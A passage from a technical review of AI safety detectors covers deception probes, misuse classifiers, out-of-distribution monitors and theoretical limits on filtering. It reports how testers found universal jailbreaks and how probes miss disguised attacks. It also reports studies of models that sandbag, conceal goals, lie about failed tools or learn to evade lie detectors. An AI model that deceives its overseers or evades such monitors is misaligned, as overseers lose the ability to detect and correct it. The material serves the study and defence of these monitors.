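Even the best possible average margin, 0.28, is only about 0.4% of the length of a typical vector in this example, which is 64 (the square root of 4,096). Moving the average flagged vector that far is enough to unflag it. Only about 2% of flagged vectors lie more than 1 from the boundary. The average margin shrinks as the probe fires less often, falling to 0.20 when the threshold flags one vector in a million.

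All this assumes that the flagged vectors are the extreme end of a single population. Suppose instead that honest responses form one cluster, centred at 0 in the probe's direction, and deceptive responses form another with the same spread, centred at 8. With the threshold still at 3.09, the average deceptive response has a margin of about 4.9, and the probe misses about one in two million deceptive responses.

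That margin does not depend on how often deception occurs. In a million exchanges of which 10 are deceptive, this probe would flag about 1,000 honest responses, with an average margin of 0.28, and the 10 deceptive ones, with an average margin of 4.9. The average margin over all flagged responses is 0.32, so someone who measured only that average would wrongly conclude that lies are easy to hide from this probe. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce the expected number of false alarms to less than one and still catch 99.9% of deceptive responses.

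*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves that a linear rule is also the most robust way to separate two Gaussian clusters with equal spread, even if one is much rarer. Rarity affects only the best threshold. With 10 deceptive responses in a million, the threshold that minimises total errors is about 5.4. If an attacker can move every vector by up to 2, it rises to 6.9, because avoiding false alarms on the many honest responses outweighs catching the few deceptive ones. But people trying to evade a probe move only the deceptive vectors. Moving the deceptive cluster from 8 to 6 lowers the best threshold to 4.9, so a developer who used the standard definition of robustness, in which every vector can move, would raise the threshold when they should lower it.

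What matters, then, is whether deceptive activations form a separate cluster, and how far away it is in the direction the probe reads.

### What test scores imply about the distance

Published scores allow a rough estimate. If the two clusters have equal spread and their centres are d standard deviations apart in the probe's direction, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. The catch rate is Φ(d − 2.33) at a false-alarm rate of 1% and Φ(d − 3.09) at 0.1%.

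| Distance d | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |
| 8 | above 0.9999 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on models that concealed insider trading, sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on safety evaluations, or played characters with a reason to lie. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets including insider trading and sandbagging. On the role-playing dataset, it caught 96% of deceptive responses at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, which suggests a distance of about 4.1.

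That catch rate depended on how the threshold was set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had calibrated the threshold on the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the harmless responses, although the probe classifies each response by its average score. When they calibrated it on those averages instead, the catch rate fell to 73.2%, or a distance of about 2.9. At that distance, a typical lie scores just below the threshold that gives 0.1% false alarms.

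Scores on other tests were lower still. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, equivalent to a distance of 0.7. The highest score was 0.984, on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, and the lowest was 0.374, worse than guessing. The probe's false alarms included a lot of innocent fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company.

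Yet a probe trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, equivalent to a distance of 3.5 or more. Some of that separation may come from incidental features of each dataset, but the result suggests that the clusters often exist and that a probe trained on other examples uses the wrong direction.

### Finding the right direction

If the centres of the honest and deceptive clusters are a distance D apart, and the probe's weight vector is at an angle θ to the line from the honest centre to the deceptive one, the distance between the centres in the probe's direction is D cos θ. For example, if D is 8 and θ is 75 degrees, that distance is about 2. If θ is more than 90 degrees, deceptive responses score lower on average than honest ones.

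In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained a probe on the role-playing dataset and applied it to three others. They also trained a separate probe on each of those three datasets, using only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most.

| Test | AUROC of the role-playing probe | AUROC after training on the test's own kind of data |
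|---|---|---|
| Concealing insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denying insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information was therefore present, but the role-playing probe mostly missed it. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled test data to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, a probe with weights learned only from role-playing nearly matched the specially trained ones on the first and third tests. A developer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect can't choose directions that way, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction and judge which would carry over to new situations. This raised the score to 0.881 for insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

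Many directions in a model's activations may carry information about deception, so two training sets can easily lead to different probes. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments, repeatedly removing the directions already found and looking for more. They found about 20 such directions in one model and nearly 100 in others.

The choice of instructions strongly affects which direction a probe learns. Across 2,000 probes, Natarajan and colleagues found that the pair of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. They then trained probes using instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. When they picked the best of these probes for each dataset in hindsight, the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. In a fairer test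 on artificial examples of each kind, the matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases. They recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them and train probes for those.

Probes can also learn to detect something that merely correlates with lying in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which such a correlate conflicts with the truth. In one, the user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but ignores the format, as more truthful than "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes they tried on Llama 3.3 70B scored below 0.4, so those probes tracked whether the answer followed instructions more than whether it was true. The exception scored 0.956 on this test but zero on one involving a character's false beliefs.

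Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give false answers, so that obeying and telling the truth no longer went together. It scored 1.0 on all three tests of this kind. It also scored 0.976 at telling true answers from false ones when both followed an instruction to play someone like a conspiracy theorist, while one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes scored 0.438. They designed the training data to address these particular confusions and expect that others remain.

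### Lies that come from training

Tests so far have mostly used models that a prompt told or pressured to lie. A model that learned to lie during training may be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding. The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill design fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these answers. The AUROC of a new probe, which reads the model's activations when it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

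Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of honest answers passed, fell further for the Goldowsky-Dill design, from 0.85 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The scores had become less informative, and the threshold was no longer well placed.

More varied training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They trained several probe designs, including averages of linear probes at different layers and a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens together. They also added a question to the end of each transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and subtracted the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other. This cancels out anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

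On seven of Cooney and colleagues' hidden behaviours and one new one, the neural-network probe reached a median AUROC of 0.908. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers did about as well, at 0.913. The probes were more useful for monitoring agents with a secret side task. The best reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading the agent's actions. Performance was still improving with more training data when all the available data had been used.

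An AUROC of 0.987 corresponds to a distance of about 3.1. If the scores were bell-shaped, the probe would catch about 80% of bad steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about half at 0.1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms could be a problem in real use.

More varied training data doesn't always help. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models, rather than probes, to detect lies. The models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and combining more datasets did not close the gap.

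Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model check which responses were lies, about a quarter of the labels changed. Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt can alter what a model believes, in which case an answer that contradicts its usual view may be sincere. If a tenth of the responses labelled deceptive were actually honest, even a perfect detector would score only 0.95.

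The evidence so far therefore supports two clusters more than one, at least for kinds of deception that resemble the training data. But the measured distances are mostly between 1 and 4, not 8, and they can fall almost to zero for unfamiliar kinds of deception.

### Distance in activations is not distance in text

Someone who can only edit text can't produce every possible activation vector, so a small edit may not evade the probe even if a small change to the activations would.

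A small edit to the prompt might evade a probe even if its margin is large, because changing one word can move the activations a long way. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of these denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but 2% when it described the user as being on the free plan, at the same false-alarm rate. This may not count as evasion, because the denials to free users may not have been lies. The training had kept the model's behaviour towards those users close to normal, and the researchers suggest that it may not "believe" it has the hidden goal when serving them.

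Activations can also differ when the text is identical, as with the two models that gave the same denial, one honestly and one not. This matters because a deception probe is meant to catch the model itself, and a model whose internal processing changes can produce the same sentence with different activations. Those activations are not limited to the vectors that edited text can reach, and even the margin of 4.9 in the two-cluster example is only about 8% of a typical vector's length. Models can learn to do this. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can produce either result. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors under that kind of training pressure, and they consider doing so an important next step.

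## Misuse classifiers in deployed systems

Developers have paid people to spend thousands of hours trying to evade misuse classifiers, a harder test than deception probes have undergone. These tests measure how much work evasion takes, which cannot be derived from theorems about distance.

### A filter for injuries in stories

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran an early study of this kind on fiction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) treated any physical injury to a character as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and asked the model for another.

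The system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifier on 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. It missed two of these, but it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. These false alarms did little harm to the quality of the output because the language model could generate another sentence. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

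The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means collecting examples that fool a classifier and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote snippets that contained injuries but that the classifier scored low, at first by hand and later with a tool that suggested edits. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
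|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the random snippets, the classifier missed two injuries before this training and two after it. At that rate, someone sampling at random would have to read about 50,000 snippets to find one miss, so the miss rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how long it takes to find a miss by searching deliberately.

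However, the contractors' interface accepted a snippet once its score fell below 5%. Getting below the filter's stricter threshold of 0.2% would probably have taken them longer. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, reports that after the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a snippet that contained an unmistakably violent death and scored 0.10%.

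dmz concluded that the classifier was not robust, and suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Most of those examples were also borderline, because the contractors had instructions to push the score as low as they could while keeping some injury in the text. The classifier therefore had little practice with blatant injuries in unusual wording. It was also a small model, with 304 million parameters, and had failed to learn even from the examples it was given.

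### Why wide margins cause false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold enlarges the set of items it flags. Harmful items already in the set are then at least as far from its edge as before, but the set also includes more of the harmless items that resemble them.

Anthropic gives the example that its classifiers should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. The two requests can differ by one word, so even a classifier that blocked only requests within two words of the dangerous one would also block the harmless one.

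False alarms do more harm in a chatbot than in Redwood's story generator, because each one blocks somebody's legitimate question. This harm can be large. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* used thresholds chosen to favour robustness and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The prototype consisted of two language models trained as classifiers. Anthropic started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote example prompts and replies of each kind, and the developers added translations, paraphrases and known styles of attack. One classifier checked the user's prompt. The other scored the reply after each token and stopped it if the score exceeded a threshold.

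Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, made the training examples more varied and recalibrated the thresholds. The improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic when they covered the same subjects as the prototype. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by the 0.38 percentage points mentioned earlier and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The improved classifiers also let through fewer of the attacks that people had written against the prototype. This comparison favours the newer system, since nobody had designed those attacks to evade it. But it suggests that a given margin does not always require the same rate of false alarms. Changing the threshold trades margin against false alarms, while better training can teach a classifier to separate dangerous requests from similar but harmless ones.

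### One miss and a method that works everywhere

Anthropic tested the prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400 hours).

The classifiers missed individual answers fairly often. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By this standard, more than 30 of the 113 reports participants submitted succeeded on the easiest question and four succeeded on the hardest, but no report succeeded on all ten questions. When success required full detail, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even across all of their reports.

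*Constitutional Classifiers* concentrates on universal methods because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong. The paper gives the example of a process with many independent steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step process would then be 0.6%. A universal method removes this protection because the successes are no longer independent.

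Single misses matter more when one failure is enough to cause serious harm. Redwood's study was meant to represent this situation, which could also arise with an AI agent able to do lasting damage in one action. A developer should therefore decide which kind of failure would cause the harm before choosing what to measure. Single misses could be common even if testers report finding no universal method.

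In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system guarded by its classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them using a single method for every question. The test was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

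### Screening in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. The first is Anthropic's reimplementation of the pair of classifiers from 2025. The second replaces the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. In the third, a small language model screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The fourth uses a linear probe for the screening.

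The table counts serious methods, meaning those that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Traffic refused | Serious methods found | Testers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
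| Two language models in sequence | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic ran the fourth design on traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model throughout December 2025, and it refused 0.05% of that traffic. The reimplementation of the 2025 design refused 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller than the 0.38-point increase in refusals reported for the original 2025 system would suggest. That increase was also not statistically significant. The fourth design refused slightly more traffic than the second and third, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

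The probe takes almost no compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe scores every token as Claude writes, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful reply may begin with many harmless tokens, and a probe trained to flag all of them would also flag harmless replies that begin the same way. The training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. It also averages scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd token is unlikely to stop a reply.

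When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because the scores of the probe and the classifier are less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so one can often correct the other's mistakes.

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, 110 times the share that the system finally refused. A first stage can have a low threshold, and so wide margins, because its false alarms use computing time instead of causing refusals. But a prompt gets through if it evades either stage, so the system's margin on a flagged exchange is the smaller of its distance to the nearest exchange that the probe wouldn't pass on and its distance to the nearest one that the second stage would clear. Lowering the probe's threshold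 can widen the system's margin only up to the second stage's margin.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the fourth design. They found only one serious method, after 30 hours, and it did not obtain sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers had found four methods that obtained such answers against the first design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the second, after 100 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme still found universal methods against the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

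The numbers of serious methods are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious methods on average. If each query had the same independent chance of success, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the second and third designs' rates, the expected number is about 1.7, so finding one would not be unusual. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The fourth design may be more robust than the first, but these data don't establish that it is more robust than the second or third.

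The testers averaged about 114 queries an hour, so 30 hours of work is roughly 3,400 queries. An attacker who made that many attempts on a live service would probably set off the classifiers repeatedly, giving the developer a chance to notice.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Many harmless requests resemble requests for help with hacking, because students and security staff ask about the same weaknesses that attackers exploit. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms and misses separately for several kinds of prompt, so their results show the downside of a wide margin. Four of their detectors appear below. "Long prompts" contain a lot of computer code, and "disguised attacks" are the narrative rewrites described earlier.

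| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Attacks spread over a conversation missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest 10-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Probe using the highest single-token scores | 44.0% | 0% | 70.5% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
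| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. The harmless long prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, and in a prompt that long, a 1,000-token request contributes only about 0.1% of the average. The edit distance between such a prompt and the request alone is very large, so a small margin does not explain this failure.

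The third detector avoids the problem by using the highest-scoring tokens. It misses about 8% of the short, direct attacks in the table and very few of any other kind. But a long prompt contains many tokens, any of which may score highly by chance, so the detector also flags 44% of harmless long prompts. The second detector is a compromise, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. It calculates a weighted average within each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest average, so a short suspicious passage can trigger it but a single token usually can't.

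Kramár and colleagues trained these probes only on short prompts. Training another design on long prompts gave slightly better results overall but cost 22 times as much. They estimate that running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check each prompt.

They also combined the second probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's result is final when its score is very high or very low, and the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini. This combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the error bars overlap. With other thresholds, it made fewer errors than Gemini alone and cost roughly one fiftieth as much. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, the probe can flag a prompt without confirmation from a second classifier.

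The work informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors with automated attacks instead of paid testers, so their results cannot be used to estimate how many hours a person would need to evade the detectors. Having a capable language model read the whole prompt still does not remove the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth of the disguised attacks (last column).

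### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also miss harmful behaviour because nothing like it appeared in the training data. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the detector.

Commercial classifiers are difficult to test for this weakness because their developers have already trained them on most known kinds of harm. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations. They then tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had left out of that set. Their benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), includes attempts to bypass a model's safety training as well as failures by the model itself, such as extreme flattery and lying about whether a software tool worked.

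A classifier built from Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar harmless ones. Among unfamiliar kinds of unsafe conversation, it caught 83% of replies that tried to control the user, 46% of successful attempts to bypass safety training, 0.6% of lies about missing or failed tools, and none of the replies that contained insecure code.

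A slightly lower threshold would catch near misses, which lie just outside the flagged set. Unfamiliar failures like these may instead be far from every harmful example in the training data, in a direction that hardly affects the classifier's score. When Feng and colleagues plotted one classifier's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, while the lies about tools and the insecure code lay far from that line. Lowering the threshold moves the boundary along the line, which may do little to catch inputs off to the side.

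Feng and colleagues therefore added detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is:

- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's activations are from the average for safe training conversations. It counts a given distance as larger in directions where those conversations vary little.
- Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.

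They added the weighted measure of unusualness to the classifier's score. To set the weight without unfamiliar examples, they chose the largest value that did not reduce the catch rate on familiar unsafe conversations.

Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the average catch rate across familiar and unfamiliar unsafe conversations from 39% to 45%, and adding both measures raised it to 46%. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31% to 38% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both. The gain was larger than from using a bigger classifier. In tests with another family of models, the best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a classifier with about 20 times as many parameters and no measure of unusualness. But even with the Mahalanobis distance, the Gemma classifier still missed more than 97% of the lies about missing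 or failed tools and 98% of the insecure code.

More varied training data helped with only some kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the unfamiliar kinds together and tested them on the seventh. For most kinds, this caught about as many failures as pooling the flags from six separate classifiers, each trained on one kind. Training on the six together was clearly better for detecting scheming and hidden use of tools.

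A detector based on perplexity, like the earlier filter for random keyboard-mashing, flags nearly all possible strings. The counting argument therefore applies to the small set of strings it passes, rather than to those it flags. Most of the passed strings must be close to a flagged one, but this doesn't limit how far a flagged harmful text can be from an unflagged one.

Harmless conversations can also be unusual, which can cause false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the training data. The original classifier flagged none of them, but the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines what is normal, the rate fell to 7.6%, with no loss in the average catch rate. Developers can correct many of these false alarms quickly once they identify a new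 kind of traffic and check that it is harmless.

A false-alarm rate of 7.6% is still far too high for automatic refusals, because misuse is so rare. Feng and colleagues measured all these catch rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, and even that is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest design refuses. A developer could use such a detector to select conversations for a second check, or could raise its threshold, though it would then catch fewer unfamiliar failures.

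## Limits on filters that do not rest on geometry

A filter here is a detector whose owner blocks whatever it flags. Some arguments that filters must fail come from cryptography, topology (the mathematics of continuity) and logic, and do not involve distance or the size of the flagged set. They vary greatly in how much they imply about the detectors companies use.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

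A model may be able to work out what a prompt means when a filter can't, because the filter has less computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They start with any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, they prove that there is a language model, and a program for writing prompts, such that:

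- the program runs about as fast as the source of harmless prompts;
- its prompts make the model produce harmful output;
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the harmless ones.

A filter that passes nearly all harmless prompts must therefore pass nearly all harmful ones, and better training data would not change this.

"Much faster" means that if the model can run for t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1 and depends on the cryptography. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, the theorem covers filters that run for up to a million steps, a millionth as many as the model. If ε is 0.9, the limit rises to about a sixteenth as many steps as the model. The theorem does not rule out a filter that runs for half as many steps as the model.

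Many real filters are much smaller than the models they guard. Ball and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters. But the theorem only shows that some model can be attacked in this way, and the model in the proof has a special mode for carrying out hidden instructions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls this model's behaviour contrived. It argues that the theorem still matters to a regulator who imposes a filter on models it cannot inspect, because that filter has to work for every possible model, whereas a developer's filter only has to work for the developer's own.

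The theorem also assumes that the filter has access to the prompt but not to the model's internals. This assumption does not hold for a probe, which can use the results of the model's computation, including any information the model has extracted about a hidden request.

A filter that reads the model's reply might also catch the harm. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about such filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the theorem applies to cases where working out whether a reply is harmful takes far longer than the filter can run. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

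Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. This goes further than the theorems, which rule out a low-compute external filter that works for all models but do not establish how much compute a filter for a particular model would need.

### Recent results in cryptography

The theorem about prompts assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long computation to solve, even with many processors working at once. Solving the original version, from 1996, requires squaring a number t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut, so the puzzle is secure only if factoring n is hard. The theorem also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

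In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm that beats the 2^(cn) bound for every c and also counts the solutions.

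This does not undermine time-lock puzzles, which have to be hard to solve quickly but don't need a problem that takes fully exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, which is still close to exponential. The algorithm gives no improvement for some other famous hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also gives no improvement for factoring, for which mathematicians already had much faster methods.

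Factoring could still turn out to be easy. Recht (2026) points out in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* that the security of public-key encryption does not depend on whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve). A proof that P and NP differ would therefore not show that factoring is hard.

Newer time-lock puzzles use Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from equations that each contain a small random error. This problem is part of lattice cryptography, on which Anthropic reported results in November 2026. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new attack on some versions of the problem whose equations have extra algebraic structure. The attack needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary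 computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Other findings in the same work strengthen the case for unstructured systems. These results therefore don't help a filter on ordinary hardware solve the puzzles.

The factoring puzzles are less certain to be hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. They did not name the affected cryptographic systems, but they advised moving to post-quantum standards, which they say do not share the weaknesses. If one of the weaknesses makes factoring fast, a filter could solve the original puzzles and detect what they hide. The theorem would then have to rely on lattice puzzles.

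### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call such a defence a wrapper. They assume that every possible input has a harm score, which changes gradually from one input to the next, and that inputs below some threshold are safe. Their theorem, which they checked by computer, has three further conditions:

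- **The wrapper is continuous.** Small changes to an input produce small changes in the rewritten version.
- **It preserves utility.** It leaves every safe input exactly as it was.
- **The space of inputs is connected.** It does not split into separate pieces, so any division into safe and unsafe regions leaves a border where they meet.

If some inputs are safe and others are unsafe, such a wrapper must leave unchanged at least one input whose score is exactly at the threshold, so it cannot bring every input below the threshold.

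To see why, suppose inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own harm score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. A continuous wrapper must then leave 0.5 unchanged too, because moving it would require a sudden jump.

Dropping any one of the conditions makes a complete defence possible. A discontinuous wrapper could leave inputs below 0.5 alone and send all others to 0. A wrapper that need not preserve utility could replace every prompt with the same safe one. If the only inputs are the separate points 0 and 1, a wrapper could leave 0 alone and send 1 to 0.

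Real prompts are also discrete, so no string lies halfway between two strings that differ by one token. Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps between observed prompts with a smooth surface, but the borderline input could then lie where no prompt exists. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which any wrapper that preserves utility and makes every input safe must map two different inputs to the same one. This is hardly a defect, since a system that replaces every dangerous request with "Hello" does the same.

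Bhatt and colleagues note that the model's behaviour at the threshold may also be benign, in which case the theorem is true but has no harmful consequence. To show that some clearly unsafe inputs get past the wrapper, they need the harm score to rise faster beyond the threshold than the wrapper can lower it.

They illustrated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by mapping how harmful its behaviour was as prompts became more indirect or claimed more authority. The map had 82 grid points, 66 of them unsafe. They then calculated the effect of wrappers that move prompts around this map. For one smooth wrapper, the theorem correctly predicted that 3 particular points would stay unsafe. But this wrapper moved points almost at right angles to the direction in which harm falls fastest, and 68 points were unsafe afterwards. Wrappers that could make jumps did much better. With jumps of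 up to five grid steps, 3 points stayed unsafe, and with jumps of up to eight, none did.

Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover discrete classifiers, blocklists, output filters or systems that can reject a prompt. It therefore does not apply to the misuse classifiers that Anthropic and Google have deployed. A detector with a threshold makes the kind of jump that the theorem rules out, because a tiny change in its score can turn an answer into a refusal. The paper's introduction could still mislead readers, because it lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences the paper addresses.

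### Gödel's theorem and finite sets of rules

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic can prove every truth about it. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) argues that a similar limit applies to the rules that protect AI systems. A June 2026 news release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, presented the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

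The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer prints the prompt x", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true for all but finitely many prompts. If a checker could verify a proof of one of these statements, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and then print the corresponding prompt. For large enough n, this program would be shorter than n bits, because the only part of it that grows with n is the number n itself, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits. It would then have printed a prompt that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never verify any of these statements when n is large enough.

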